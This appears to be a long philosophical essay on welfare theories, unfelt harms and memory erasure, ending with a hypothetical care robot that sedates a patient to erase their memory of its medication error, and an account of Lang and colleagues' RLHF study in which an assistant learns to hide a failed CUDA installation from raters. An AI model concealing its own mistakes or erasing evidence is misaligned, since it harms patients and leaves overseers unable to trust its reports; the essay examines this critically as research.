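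Bramble thinks the businessman's experience would almost certainly suffer even if he never suspected anything. People who don't love someone get small things wrong over the years. They are too impatient or too patient, and they miss the moments when a joke or some comfort would help. So the businessman would miss some of the pleasures of love without knowing it. To test this explanation, Bramble imagines a businessman whose severe autism prevents him from feeling those pleasures, and suggests that the family's lack of love would not make this man worse off. The assumption about autism is doubtful, but the argument needs only a person whose experience would be the same with or without love.

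Bramble explains Nozick's machine in a similar way, suggesting that perhaps no machine could supply the full range of the pleasures of friendship. A hedonist could then advise people to stay out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this contradicts the example, since Nozick says the machine can simulate loving and being loved. Bramble replies that if it really could do this, plugging in would be best, and that this sounds wrong only because we have no clear idea how such a machine would work.

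Bramble therefore describes a machine that is easier to understand. It calculates every experience a person would have had in the real world and supplies exactly those. He sees no reason to think that someone would be worse off in it, although he accepts that others will disagree.

This defence works better for betrayal than for theft. An unloving wife behaves differently from a loving one, but a coin missing from a bank vault has no effect on a collector who never visits the vault. Experientialists have to say that the theft does the collector no harm, a claim that is much easier to accept about a coin than about a marriage.

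### Experiments on the machine

Researchers have tested how far refusals of Nozick's machine reflect beliefs about welfare. People may refuse for other reasons because the scenario is so unusual. Hawkins would refuse because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, and she would want this whether or not the knowledge was good for her. Some participants gave a moral reason, saying they could not abandon a husband, a son or other dependants.

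In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in such a machine and could now leave it. Depending on the version, what awaited them outside was life in a maximum-security prison, life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, or an unspecified life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 13%, 50% and 54% of students, respectively, wanted to leave. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested Nozick's own scenario and several alternatives on first-year students.

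| Experiment | Choice | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave the machine for prison | 13% of 24 |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | 50% of 24 |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave the machine for an undescribed life | 54% of 24 |
| Weijers, 2013 | Enter Nozick's machine | 84% of 79 |
| Weijers, 2013 | Advise a stranger who has spent half his life in a more enjoyable machine | About 45% of some 80 |
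| Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments* | Enter a more enjoyable machine | 58% of 140 |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, when family and friends have all entered their own machines | 32% of 101 |
| Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* | Advise a stranger whose life would be equally happy either way | 90% of 81 |

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that people may dislike the risk of changing. His best evidence is the Monaco version. A rich artist's life would presumably be pleasant as well as real, so both a hedonist and an admirer of reality would have good reason to leave the machine. Yet half of the students wanted to stay. The prison version is less informative, because anyone who cares at all about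 pleasure has a reason to avoid prison.

De Brigard's percentages are rough because each group had only 24 students. Rowland also points out that reversing the choice does not remove status quo bias, because the machine becomes the status quo. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. About 55% of the students thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine themselves.

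Status quo bias does not explain all of that difference. In his 2018 slides, Weijers breaks the difference into steps. Rewriting the scenario to remove distractions raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the even split targeted status quo bias alone, but asking about a stranger may also have reduced that bias if people are less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

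The 2018 experiments suggest that people also care about keeping their relationships. When American adults imagined that their family and friends had already gone into separate machines, the share who would accept a place rose from 42% to 68%. They would no longer see these people in reality, but the machine would at least let them feel as if they did. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can explain this result equally well, the former because life without friends is less pleasant and the latter because reality offers less once one's friends have left it.

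Rowland's experiment is the closest to the case of the deceived businessman, because it described Boris's life as equally happy inside and outside the machine. Of the 81 participants, 73 recommended that he choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting that they thought so, and that indifferent participants should have split about evenly between the two answers.

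*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) describes a better objection. If both lives feel the same, a person loses nothing by choosing the real one. Even someone who was 99% sure of hedonism would have reason to choose reality, in case hedonism was wrong. The 90% figure therefore shows that hardly anyone is certain that reality is worthless, but it doesn't show how much people think reality is worth.

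Rowland suggests that many people regard pleasure as the most important part of welfare but not the only part. This would explain why nearly everyone prefers reality when pleasure is equal, and why about half give it up for a much more enjoyable life. *How To Use the Experience Machine* (Lin 2016) concludes that comparing lives with identical experiences gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not refute it. The experiments make it unreasonable to reject hedonism just because most people refuse Nozick's machine.

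These studies are less informative about concealed loss, since none of them covered a single hidden event in an otherwise ordinary life. Weijers mentions that non-philosophers answer confidently when he asks whether an event they never experience, even indirectly, can make their lives go worse. They often contradict themselves when he then asks about an insult behind their backs. Developers who surveyed the public about hidden harms could get whichever answer they wanted by choosing between the general question and the example.

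Some experientialists try to explain away the intuition. Crisp suggests that early humans who valued honesty and real achievement were harder to deceive and better at hunting, so we inherited their values whether or not those values are correct. Matthew Silverstein, in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), argues that we want contact with reality because that desire usually leads to happiness. Bramble, although a hedonist, is not persuaded by either explanation. He asks how a desire for reality would turn into a belief that reality is good for other people, and which intuitions about welfare would survive if we discarded all those that, like an aversion to pain, have an evolutionary origin.

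### What happens after death

Bramble's own argument for the experience requirement is that if something could harm people without affecting their experience, it could also harm them after they had died. But nothing, he claims, can benefit or harm the dead, so nothing can harm people without affecting their experience.

Bramble supports the claim about the dead with the examples of Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who badly wanted others to appreciate their work and died almost unknown. Most of us still think their lives were sad, but if later events could benefit them, their enormous fame should mean that their lives were not so unfortunate. Bramble concedes that fame after death might be a very small benefit, but he sees no principled reason why it should always be small.

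Nagel would reject the claim that nothing can harm the dead, because he thinks that breaking a promise to a dying man after his death injures him. But people who disagree with Nagel can still resist Bramble's argument, because some things that don't depend on experience do depend on being alive. A dead collector has no beliefs about the coin, so nobody can deceive him about it. If false beliefs are bad for people, they can be bad only for the living. Bramble's argument is therefore stronger against theories that value fame or the satisfaction of desires than against theories that value knowledge.

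*The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare*, the 2021 paper that framed this dispute, argues for experientialism by asking which beings have welfare. Suppose that all sentient beings have welfare and nothing else does. Experientialism explains why, since a thing with no experience can't have welfare if welfare depends only on experience. If achievement or satisfied desires also count, it is harder to explain why an unconscious machine with goals could not have welfare. But sentience might be what qualifies a being for welfare even if its welfare also depends on other things.

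### Getting what one wants, or knowing what one has

Rejecting experientialism leaves open what else matters. Hawkins distinguishes theories that value the facts themselves from theories that value knowing them, and compares four possible lives to bring out the difference. The coin collector, who wants the coin to be safe, can illustrate them:

- In life A, a thief takes the coin and the collector knows.
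- In life B, the coin is safe and the collector knows.
- In life C, a thief takes the coin but the collector believes that it is safe.
- In life D, the coin is safe but the collector believes that a thief has taken it.

A desire theorist would rank B and D above A and C, because the coin is safe in both. Someone who valued only knowledge would rank A and B above C and D. A hedonist would prefer B and C, because the collector is not upset in either.

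This affects whether a care robot does harm if it learns of the theft and says nothing. On desire theory, the thief has harmed the collector and the robot's silence adds no harm, unless the collector also wants to know or could have recovered the coin. On a theory that values knowledge, the theft does no harm, but the silence does if it keeps the collector from finding out. Hawkins notes that philosophers have often treated desire theory as the obvious alternative to hedonism and overlooked theories based on knowledge. Many people will want to count both the theft and the silence as harms.

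Desire theory has difficulties too. Griffin (1998), in *'Wellbeing', 'welfare', 'utility' and 'quality of life'*, wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but does not believe that their flourishing will make his own life better. A desire theorist must therefore exclude some desires. The experience requirement would exclude Griffin's desire, but it would also exclude the businessman's desire for a loving wife. Griffin instead abandons pure desire theory and says that only certain things improve a life.

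The experience machine is also a problem for desire theory. Some people say they would happily plug in, and if that is what they most want, desire theory implies that the machine would be better for them. Bramble suspects most of us would think these people were making a mistake. Nozick also thought they were mistaken. He held that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters.

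### Who writes the list

Griffin's list contains happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations, and he leaves room for more. He says that we compile it by identifying what makes life better. Philosophers do this by thinking about examples such as the businessman, so the list is no more reliable than the intuitions that the machine experiments tried to test. No item that Griffin names clearly makes an unfelt violation a harm, because a patient violated while unconscious loses no happiness, accomplishment or friends. To count the violation as a harm, the theory needs a further item, such as autonomy or control over one's body. A company that wrote a list for an AI system would be choosing the items for all of its users, many of whom would have chosen differently.

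Somebody also has to decide how much each item counts. Suppose a short list contains only pleasure and knowledge of one's own affairs. The coin collector's welfare is then

*w* = *p* + *gk*

where *p* is pleasure minus distress, *k* is 1 if the collector knows about the theft and 0 if not, and *g* is what that knowledge is worth in units of pleasure. The news would cause 30 units of distress. Telling the collector is therefore better for them if *g* is more than 30, and silence is better if it is less. No theory supplies the number. Rowland's participants evidently thought that contact with reality was worth something, and more than half of Weijers's thought that a much more enjoyable life was worth more. Neither result would tell a robot what to do about the coin.

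The right weight may also differ from person to person. Hawkins repeats Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers in his final illness because he would rather think clearly in torment than have his thoughts dulled. A care robot with one fixed set of weights would either have sedated Freud against his judgment or left many other patients in pain. Hedonists must also weigh a short, severe pain against a long, mild one, but they are at least comparing harms of the same kind.

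The most common objection to objective lists is that something can hardly be good for people who care nothing for it. Bramble quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who called the opposite view "an intolerably alienated conception" of a person's good. The resonance constraint is the requirement that a person's good must appeal to that person in some way. Imagine a collector who has told everyone never to pass on bad news that cannot be put right. Hearing about an unrecoverable coin would cause this collector 30 units of distress, and it is hard to see what the collector would gain from it.

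Bramble thinks the constraint is false because it would rule out some pleasures too. In his example, a grumpy old man despises the Beatles and doesn't want to enjoy them. To his horror, he finds himself humming along to a song his wife has put on. Bramble thinks the pleasure is good for the man in one respect, even though he would rather not have had it. If that is right, people can reject something that is good for them, and an objective-list theorist can say the same about knowledge.

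But the old man is enjoying the music despite himself, so the pleasure does have some appeal to him. Unwanted knowledge that brings neither pleasure nor practical benefit has no such appeal. The objection is therefore still serious for list theories, at least where a person has thought about the matter and asked not to know. It has little force in the more common case, where people would want to know but nobody has asked them.

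### Examinations under anaesthesia

Medical students in several countries have practised pelvic and rectal examinations on patients anaesthetised for surgery, sometimes without the patients' consent. In April 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services wrote to the country's teaching hospitals and medical schools about reports of such examinations. It also issued guidance that hospitals must obtain written informed consent before students and other trainees perform sensitive examinations for teaching, particularly on anaesthetised patients. The guidance covers examinations of the breasts, pelvis, prostate and rectum, and applies to hospitals that participate in the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid.

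Such an examination is usually painless and leaves no injury, and many patients never learn of it. But some find out, from a student or from their records, so the violation does not always go unfelt. In *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000), the legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute describe a graver case with no such effects. A man rapes an unconscious woman, who suffers no injury and never finds out. He dies in an accident straight afterwards, so he cannot tell anyone or attack anybody else. Gardner and Shute conclude that he has not harmed her, because her life is no worse as a result, but that he has still done her a very serious wrong by using her as a mere object.

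Gardner and Shute accept that rape usually causes terrible harm, but they argue that this harm cannot be the basic explanation of why rape is wrong. A woman who learns that she was raped will feel violated, and her feeling is justified because the rapist did violate her. Nagel reasons similarly about betrayal, but he infers that it must be a misfortune for its victim even before the victim discovers it. Gardner and Shute infer only that the rape must already have been a wrong, so experientialists can accept their whole argument. An objective-list theorist who counts control over one's body as part of welfare would say that the woman's life went worse even if she never learned of the rape.

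Experientialists can also support the 2024 guidance. Gardner and Shute argue that the law can forbid a harmless act if allowing such acts would cause harm. If hospitals could examine unconscious patients as they liked, people would hear about it, and some would be frightened or put off having surgery. But this reason applies only if people find out. If a hospital kept the practice perfectly secret, nobody would be frightened, and an experientialist could object only that the hospital wronged its patients. A system that only minimised harm, as experientialists understand it, could not take that wrong into account.

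### What each theory counts as harm

Forgotten pain can count as a harm under hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory, and it counts in full under hedonism. The theories differ more on concealed loss and unfelt violation. Under desire theory, the answer depends on what the person wants, and under objective-list theory, it depends on what is on the list.

| Case | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
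|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten pain | A harm, counted in full for as long as the patient felt it | A harm, because the patient wanted the pain to stop | A harm, if freedom from pain is on the list |
| Erased memory | The original distress counts in full; the removal is a harm only if it makes later experience worse | The removal is a harm if the person wanted to keep the memory | The removal is a harm in one respect if knowledge of one's past is on the list |
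| Concealed loss | No harm, unless the loss affects the person's experience in some other way | A harm, if the person wanted to keep what they lost | A harm, if the loss or the ignorance of it damages something on the list, such as friendship or knowledge |
| Unfelt violation | No harm, though it may be a serious wrong | A harm, if the person wanted nobody to do this without consent | A harm, if autonomy or control over one's body is on the list |

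## Whether removing a memory is itself a harm

People can judge the erasure of a memory separately from the remembered event. Someone might think that an assault was terrible but forgetting it was a relief, or that an overheard insult was trivial but no one had the right to erase the victim's memory of it. In one real case, the staff disagreed about an erasure while the patient was still on the operating table.

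### An overheard diagnosis

The surgeon Scott Haig described the case in Time (2007), more than a decade after it happened. A patient he calls Ellen had a lump at the inner end of her collarbone and had been treated for cancer years before. She was afraid of not waking up from a general anaesthetic and was "adamant about not going under", so Haig agreed to do the biopsy under a local one. She accepted some sedation if the doctors thought it necessary, and an anaesthetist stood by. A nurse was supposed to hold a telephone to Haig's ear when the laboratory had examined the sample, but the pathologist spoke over the intercom instead. He could not hear Haig trying to stop him, and he told the whole room that it was a really bad cancer.

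Ellen shrieked and cried out about her children. The anaesthetist had connected propofol to her drip as soon as he heard the word "cancer", and now he injected it. She woke ten minutes later, cheerful and unaware that she had been asleep. Haig told her that the procedure had gone smoothly and that they would have to wait for the final results. He planned to give her the bad news once he had a proper diagnosis and had arranged for cancer specialists. Haig never told her about the intercom, and she died of the disease about six years later.

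Three nurses stared accusingly at the two doctors. Haig took them to be asking how anyone could steal a patient's memory of the last ten minutes without consent. He congratulated the anaesthetist at the time, but later wrote that something about the episode had "the unmistakable quality of wrong."

The drug may not have worked quite as Haig believed. *Memories removed* (McCredie, 2014) discusses the case, and an editor's note added two days later reports that a senior Australian anaesthetist doubted whether propofol removes memories from before the injection. In the eye-surgery study, propofol made patients worse at recalling words they had just learned, but they could still recognise the words. Ellen received the drug within moments of the announcement, when the memory had barely begun to form, and Haig mentions no test of what she remembered. The ethical question is easier to see if we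 assume that she forgot everything.

The doctors stopped Ellen's panic, removed her memory of the announcement, postponed the diagnosis and kept quiet about the intercom for the rest of her life. These acts need different defences. Stopping the panic relieved distress she was feeling at the time. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Off Our Meds* (2014), Haig defends not reminding her by saying she would get the bad news sooner or later, and that doctors shouldn't cause unnecessary "psychic pain". This is a reasonable defence of the delay, but it doesn't explain six years of silence about the intercom, because once Ellen knew she had cancer, hearing how she had first found out would have been much less of a shock.

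### Glannon's argument and the replies

Walter Glannon, the philosopher who disagreed with Levy about consciousness during surgery, thinks that the anaesthetist's action was justified. His argument is mainly about patients who unexpectedly become aware under general anaesthesia, and he extends it to Ellen. He thinks that an anaesthetist may give an amnestic without consent under these conditions:

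- Nobody could have foreseen the experience.
- Remembering it could cause lasting psychological harm.
- The drug is safe and effective, has no foreseeable bad consequences and leaves other memories alone.
- Most patients would probably want it.
- Asking is not feasible, because the patient is too distressed to decide or because the drug would no longer work by the time they had decided.

Glannon wants patients to choose when there is time to ask them. If someone reports after an operation that they were awake, he thinks doctors should tell them about any drug that could erase the memory, including what is not known about the drug. He also favours asking patients before surgery, even though the question may worry them, because it gives them some control over what happens when they can't speak for themselves. He leaves open whether the anaesthetist should have told Ellen afterwards.

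Ellen could not have made an informed decision while she was screaming. But someone could probably have foreseen what happened. Haig was expecting a report on a suspected cancer within 15 minutes, and his patient was awake. He could have asked her beforehand what she would want if bad news arrived while she was on the table.

The legal scholar Adam Kolber doubts that Ellen's consent covered the injection. In *Freedom of Memory, Part 2* (2008), he points out that she probably had physical pain in mind when she agreed to sedation. The law lets doctors skip consent in an emergency, and that exception might have applied if she had been thrashing dangerously. Otherwise, the injection arguably went against what she had asked for, and the staff could have been liable for negligence or even battery.

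In *The limited right to alter memory* (2014), his reply to Glannon, Kolber says he thinks patients should ordinarily be free to erase the memory of waking during surgery, because they have little to lose. He makes an exception for a patient who wakes to find a member of the surgical team raping her. Erasing the memory could spare her severe trauma, but it might remove the only chance of a prosecution. Doctors could sometimes record her account first, but some treatments work only if given before the legal system can take proper testimony, and courts often exclude out-of-court statements as hearsay. Kolber also imagines a patient who overhears two surgeons planning to set fire to the hospital. He argues that such a patient may have a moral duty to keep the memory, and that the state could then restrict its erasure.

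Glannon would let the victim decide whether to forget, even after a crime, partly because traumatic memories can be unreliable evidence. He accepts that the evidence is better when several people accuse the same doctor, as happened with a Toronto anaesthetist convicted of sexually assaulting 21 sedated patients. That case also supports Kolber, because if those women had each chosen to forget, that might have been good for each of them and left the anaesthetist free to assault others.

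The anaesthetist Andrew Davidson thought that Glannon had raised more questions than he had answered. Davidson observed that doctors already permit some pain if the patient will forget it. This makes Ellen's injection seem less unusual, since anaesthetists routinely cause amnesia. The difference is that a patient having conscious sedation normally knows beforehand to expect amnesia.

Shepherd, in *Minimizing harm via psychological intervention*, proposes telling patients before surgery that they might wake up during it, what that could be like and how to cope. He draws his evidence from other parts of medicine. A US survey found that between 2% and 9% of mothers had PTSD after giving birth, and research links lower rates to what women expected and how much control they felt they had. Shepherd admits that a woman in labour has support and abilities that a paralysed patient lacks. He also cites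 a randomised trial in intensive care, where staff and sometimes relatives kept diaries of what was happening to patients. The diaries reduced new cases of PTSD, perhaps because they helped patients fill gaps in their memories and correct delusions. If so, some patients recover better with more information about a frightening episode, which counts against assuming that forgetting is the kindest treatment. Glannon (2019), in *Anesthesia, Amnesia and Recall*, considers psychological interventions alongside drugs.

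### What people use memories for

Remembering a bad experience can protect a person. The man with the two toasters kept getting shocks because he couldn't remember the earlier ones. Memories also help people predict their own behaviour. *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, by Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu, gives the example of a soldier who has forgotten what he did in a war. He may hold false beliefs about his own courage or cruelty, which could matter in the next crisis.

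But people can draw false conclusions about themselves from accurate memories. Erler (2022), in *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, borrows Glannon's example of a young scientist who makes a serious factual error in a conference talk and cannot answer the experts who point it out. The memory helps him if he concludes that he must prepare better. If he instead wrongly concludes that he has no talent and takes a clerical job, he would have had a truer view of himself without the memory.

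Memories matter to relationships too. Liao and colleagues imagine someone who is hit by a drunk driver and has a treatment that softens the memory. When the driver later asks for forgiveness, the victim may grant it too easily, without any resentment to overcome. According to Trakas's *Ethics and Memory*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit holds that nobody can forgive a wrong they have forgotten. Erler adds cases in which erasing a memory may harm other people. A parent who has erased the memory of being bullied may be less able to help a bullied daughter. A man who erases his memories of unprotected sex, hoping to settle down, may put his next partner at risk.

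*Memory Modification and Authenticity* argues that losing an important memory can leave a gap in a person's account of who they are. They may no longer understand why they acted as they did or how they ended up where they are. Other people can sometimes supply the missing facts, but it is harder for them to explain the person's own life to them. This is a strong reason to be careful about removing memories of years of marriage or military service, but a weak reason to preserve the memory of a few seconds on an operating table.

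### Authenticity and relief

In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, worried most about the loss of self-understanding. The Council warned that "if enfeebled memory can cripple identity, selectively altered memory can distort it" (quoted in *A practical approach to the ethical use of memory modulating technologies*), and that people might become happier by giving up their truthful identities.

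It is not obvious what a truthful identity is. Erler's earlier paper, *Does memory modification threaten our authenticity?*, reviews several accounts of authenticity and defends a version of the idea that each person has a "true self". On a rival account, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, people are authentic when they act on preferences they wholeheartedly identify with.

The accounts can disagree about the same person. In *Memory-Modulation*, Lavazza (2018) retells Erler's story of two friends, Elisabeth and Sonya, who were bullied by classmates. Years later, the classmates invite them to parties. Sonya goes happily, but Elisabeth wants an apology first. She wishes she were more like Sonya, so she takes propranolol, and her resentment fades although she still knows what happened. She now treats the bullies as if she had forgiven them, though they have never apologized. If she wholeheartedly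 wanted this change, Frankfurt's account gives her no reason for regret. But someone who thinks her demand for an apology expressed her true self will say she has lost something, even though all her beliefs about the past are correct.

Erler's 2022 paper concentrates on a simpler ideal he calls clear-eyedness, which means living with reasonably accurate beliefs about oneself and one's past. An objective-list theorist could treat this as part of welfare. Sceptics reply that memories are too unreliable for erasure to make much difference. In one study, people's recollections of how they had heard about the Challenger space shuttle disaster averaged only 2.95 out of 7 for accuracy two and a half years later. But a study of memories of the September 11 attacks found about 70% accuracy after three years, and people generally remember the gist of an event better than its details. Erler adds that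 erasure would probably work best soon after an event, when the memory is still fairly accurate, and Ellen's memory was correct and only seconds old.

The relief that treatment can bring weighs against these concerns. IAI's *Emotion and memory can't be safely separated* describes a woman who, more than a year after discovering her husband's affair, compared the pain to a monster clawing out her heart. After three sessions of reconsolidation therapy, the pain had faded into the background and she could get on with her life. The evidence for such therapy is mixed, as the propranolol trials showed, but it would be hard to argue that she should have kept suffering for the sake of authenticity. Kolber (2006), in *Therapeutic Forgetting*, objects that many of the Council's concerns unjustifiably favour the mental abilities people naturally have. He argues for a "freedom of memory" based on each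 person's interest in controlling their own mind.

The woman still knew about the affair, so her treatment gives much better support to weakening memories than to erasing them. The short list of pleasure and knowledge that we used for the coin collector shows how much this matters. Suppose that a memory will cause 40 units of distress, that weakening it would remove 30 of them, and that knowing what happened is worth *g* units to the person. Leaving side effects aside, the options are worth:

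- Keep the memory: *g* − 40
- Weaken the memory: *g* − 10
- Erase the memory: 0

Erasing a memory is better than keeping it when *g* is below 40, but better than weakening it only when *g* is below 10. A study that compared erasure only with no treatment would therefore make erasure look suitable for many more people than it is.

Erler reaches a similar view without numbers. He suggests that someone who was bullied might lose the vivid recollection but keep the knowledge that it happened, which would probably hurt less. He doesn't think people who go further always act wrongly. The scientist might do best to keep the memory of the failed talk and learn from it, but Erler thinks it would be harsh to condemn him for choosing an easier life. Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, likewise leave the decision to individuals, provided they have no duty to keep the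 memory and don't harm others, or themselves in certain ways.

The freedom to alter one's own memories also counts against altering other people's without their consent. According to Trakas, defenders of freedom of memory hold that it gives others a duty not to interfere, and that unwanted erasure should be a crime.

### How far an experientialist can object

Experientialists count removing a memory as a harm only if it makes the person's later experience worse, but they can still object to many erasures. The person may walk into the same danger again, feel troubled by a gap they can't explain, or stay afraid without remembering why. *Disembodied neurorights?* (Guevara and Muñoz, 2025) cites the further concern that people who lose a painful memory also lose the chance to make something good of it, for example by helping others who have suffered in the same way.

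These objections depend on the erasure having side effects. Grau's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind and the Morality of Memory* discusses a film in which a company removes people's memories of former lovers, with unhappy results. Grau asks whether there would still be any reason to reject the procedure if it were reliable, safe and effective. If the person's later experience were no worse, an experientialist could at most call the erasure a wrong rather than a harm.

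Ellen's case comes close to this. She gained a calm evening with her family, and nothing in Haig's account suggests that the missing minutes ever troubled her. An experientialist should probably conclude that the injection did her good, and has less reason to object to an erasure the fewer traces it leaves.

Other theories imply some harm, though not much. A desire theorist can say that the injection frustrated Ellen's strong desire to stay conscious. She probably also wanted to learn her diagnosis from someone who was looking at her. An objective-list theorist can count her lasting ignorance of the intercom as a loss of knowledge, but that knowledge was a small part of what she needed to know about her illness. The nurses' complaint about consent doesn't depend on how large these losses were.

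### Conditions for acceptable erasure

Consent should come before a memory is removed, because a person who has lost a memory cannot judge the loss. Neither Ellen's cheerfulness when she woke nor the burns patient's low evening rating was a sign of approval. The consent also has to cover forgetting, since someone may welcome relief from pain and still want to hear everything the doctors say. In an emergency nobody could have foreseen, telling the person afterwards can partly make up for not asking. Doctors could do this without reviving the full distress by saying that they gave a drug that affects memory and letting the patient decide how much more to hear.

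The erasure should also leave the person who loses the memory better off than the best alternative would, whether that is weakening the memory, talking to the person or waiting. Benefits to others, such as a quiet operating room for the staff, don't count towards this.

Erasure should also be precise. Propofol, if it works backwards at all, affects memory of everything that happened in the minutes before the injection, not just a chosen remark. It may also leave part of the target memory behind, and Glannon warns that an implicit fear memory can do more damage than one a person can consciously recall. No current method can reliably delete a chosen memory, so this condition rules out most erasure of established memories for now, even for people who want it.

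A record of the erased event should survive outside the person's mind. Without one, nobody can warn the person about a repeated danger, investigate a crime or answer questions later. Erler expects such questions because people who know they have had a memory removed will be curious about it. The person needs access to the record, and someone other than whoever erased the memory should keep it.

Finally, somebody whose conduct a memory would expose should not decide to remove it, even with good intentions. Kolber notes that the injection that eased Ellen's distress also removed some of the evidence against the anaesthetist who gave it. She could not complain that he had put her under against her wishes, because she did not know that she had been asleep. Any successful erasure without consent has this effect, since the victim forgets the grounds for complaint. Nothing suggests that Ellen's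 anaesthetist was protecting himself, but an anaesthetist who wanted to protect himself could have given the same drug at the same moment.

### An agent that erases its own mistake

Suppose the burns patient sees the label on the antibiotic and realises that the care robot has given the wrong one. The patient is frightened and angry. The robot has propofol at hand for dressing changes and injects some at once. The patient wakes up calm and remembers nothing about the label.

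The patient agreed to sedation for dressing changes, not to having this memory erased. The drug might spare the patient 30 units of distress that evening. But with the memory, the patient would have checked the next label, asked for a doctor and understood the two extra days in hospital. The drug may also have erased other things from the same few minutes, such as a nurse's instructions, or left the patient with a distrust of the robot that they can't explain. The robot has plainly removed evidence of its own mistake, and if it writes the ward's log, it also controls the only other record of the error.

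The robot could erase a memory without intending a cover-up, by following a rule to relieve distress as sincerely as Ellen's anaesthetist tried to help her. Its developers could not tell a cover-up from an attempt to relieve distress by watching the injection, and asking the patient would be useless. The damage would also grow with each mistake. The Toronto case was stronger because many patients could describe what the same man had done. If a robot had erased every such memory, its patients would have no complaints to compare.

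The conditions allow some erasures of this kind. On admission, the patient might have said that they would rather forget anything frightening that happened during treatment and hear about it the next day. A doctor who had no part in the error could then decide whether the drug was worth its risks, and the ward could keep a log that the robot could not edit. In the morning, someone would explain what had gone wrong with the antibiotic. The patient would not remember the panic, but would know about the mistake and could still refuse to have the robot back.

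## How an AI can be rewarded for concealing events or altering memory

The care robot that injected propofol after a patient read the antibiotic label may have been following a rule to relieve distress. Even without such a rule, a robot that learns from people's ratings can learn to hide its mistakes because hidden mistakes get better ratings. Researchers have worked out when this happens under the most common method of training AI on human judgments.

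### Training on what people see

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between two answers at a time. A program learns from many such choices to score any example of the AI system's behaviour, and developers then train the system to behave in ways that score highly.

To turn choices into scores, the method needs a model of how people choose. Let *G*(*s*) be the true return of a sequence of events *s*, meaning its total value to the person choosing. The usual assumption is that the person prefers *s* to another sequence *s*′ with probability

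*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′))))

where *β* is higher for people who choose more reliably. If *β* is 1 and the two sequences are equally good, *P* is 50%. If *s* is better by 2 units, *P* is 88%. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so enough choices reveal how much better any sequence is than any other, which is all the training needs.

This reasoning assumes that people see everything that happens. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when they don't. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the average return under that belief. Standard RLHF doesn't account for the rater's belief, so it learns the believed return, *G*obs(*s*), which is how good *s* seems to the rater. It then trains the system to maximise *G*obs instead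 of the true return, *G*.

The rater can be wrong in either direction:

- Overestimation error = max(0, *G*obs − *G*)
- Underestimation error = max(0, *G* − *G*obs)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a policy, or overall way of behaving, can compare badly with another. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average believed return. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return. An overjustifying system sacrifices true return to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

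Their Theorem 4.5 applies when events fully determine what the rater sees. If RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best one, and would not have selected the best one, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy.

Believed return minus true return equals overestimation minus underestimation. The selected policy has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

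Lang and colleagues use "deception" to mean the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so a system can be deceptive without intending to deceive anyone. Training can produce this pattern in a system that has no concept of a rater. In another of their examples, a policy hides bad luck that it could not have prevented.

### Hiding a failed installation

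In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant can install a driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use a graphics chip. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of it. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows no trace of it, and the rater cannot tell whether the assistant failed or never tried.

Installing the driver is worth 1 unit. Installing CUDA is worth another 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more because the person dislikes hidden errors. Suppose a rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure.

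| What happens | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Both installations succeed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the assistant hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |

The cases in the last two rows have the same believed return because they produce the same log. The rater averages −5 and 1, which gives −2. Hiding a failure therefore improves the rating by 2 units even though it makes things worse by 1.

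If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an assistant that logs its errors has an average true return of 3.5, which the rater estimates correctly. An assistant that hides its errors has an average true return of 3, but the rater believes it is 4.5. RLHF therefore selects the assistant that hides errors, as Lang and colleagues found when they ran the training with a simulated rater and these numbers.

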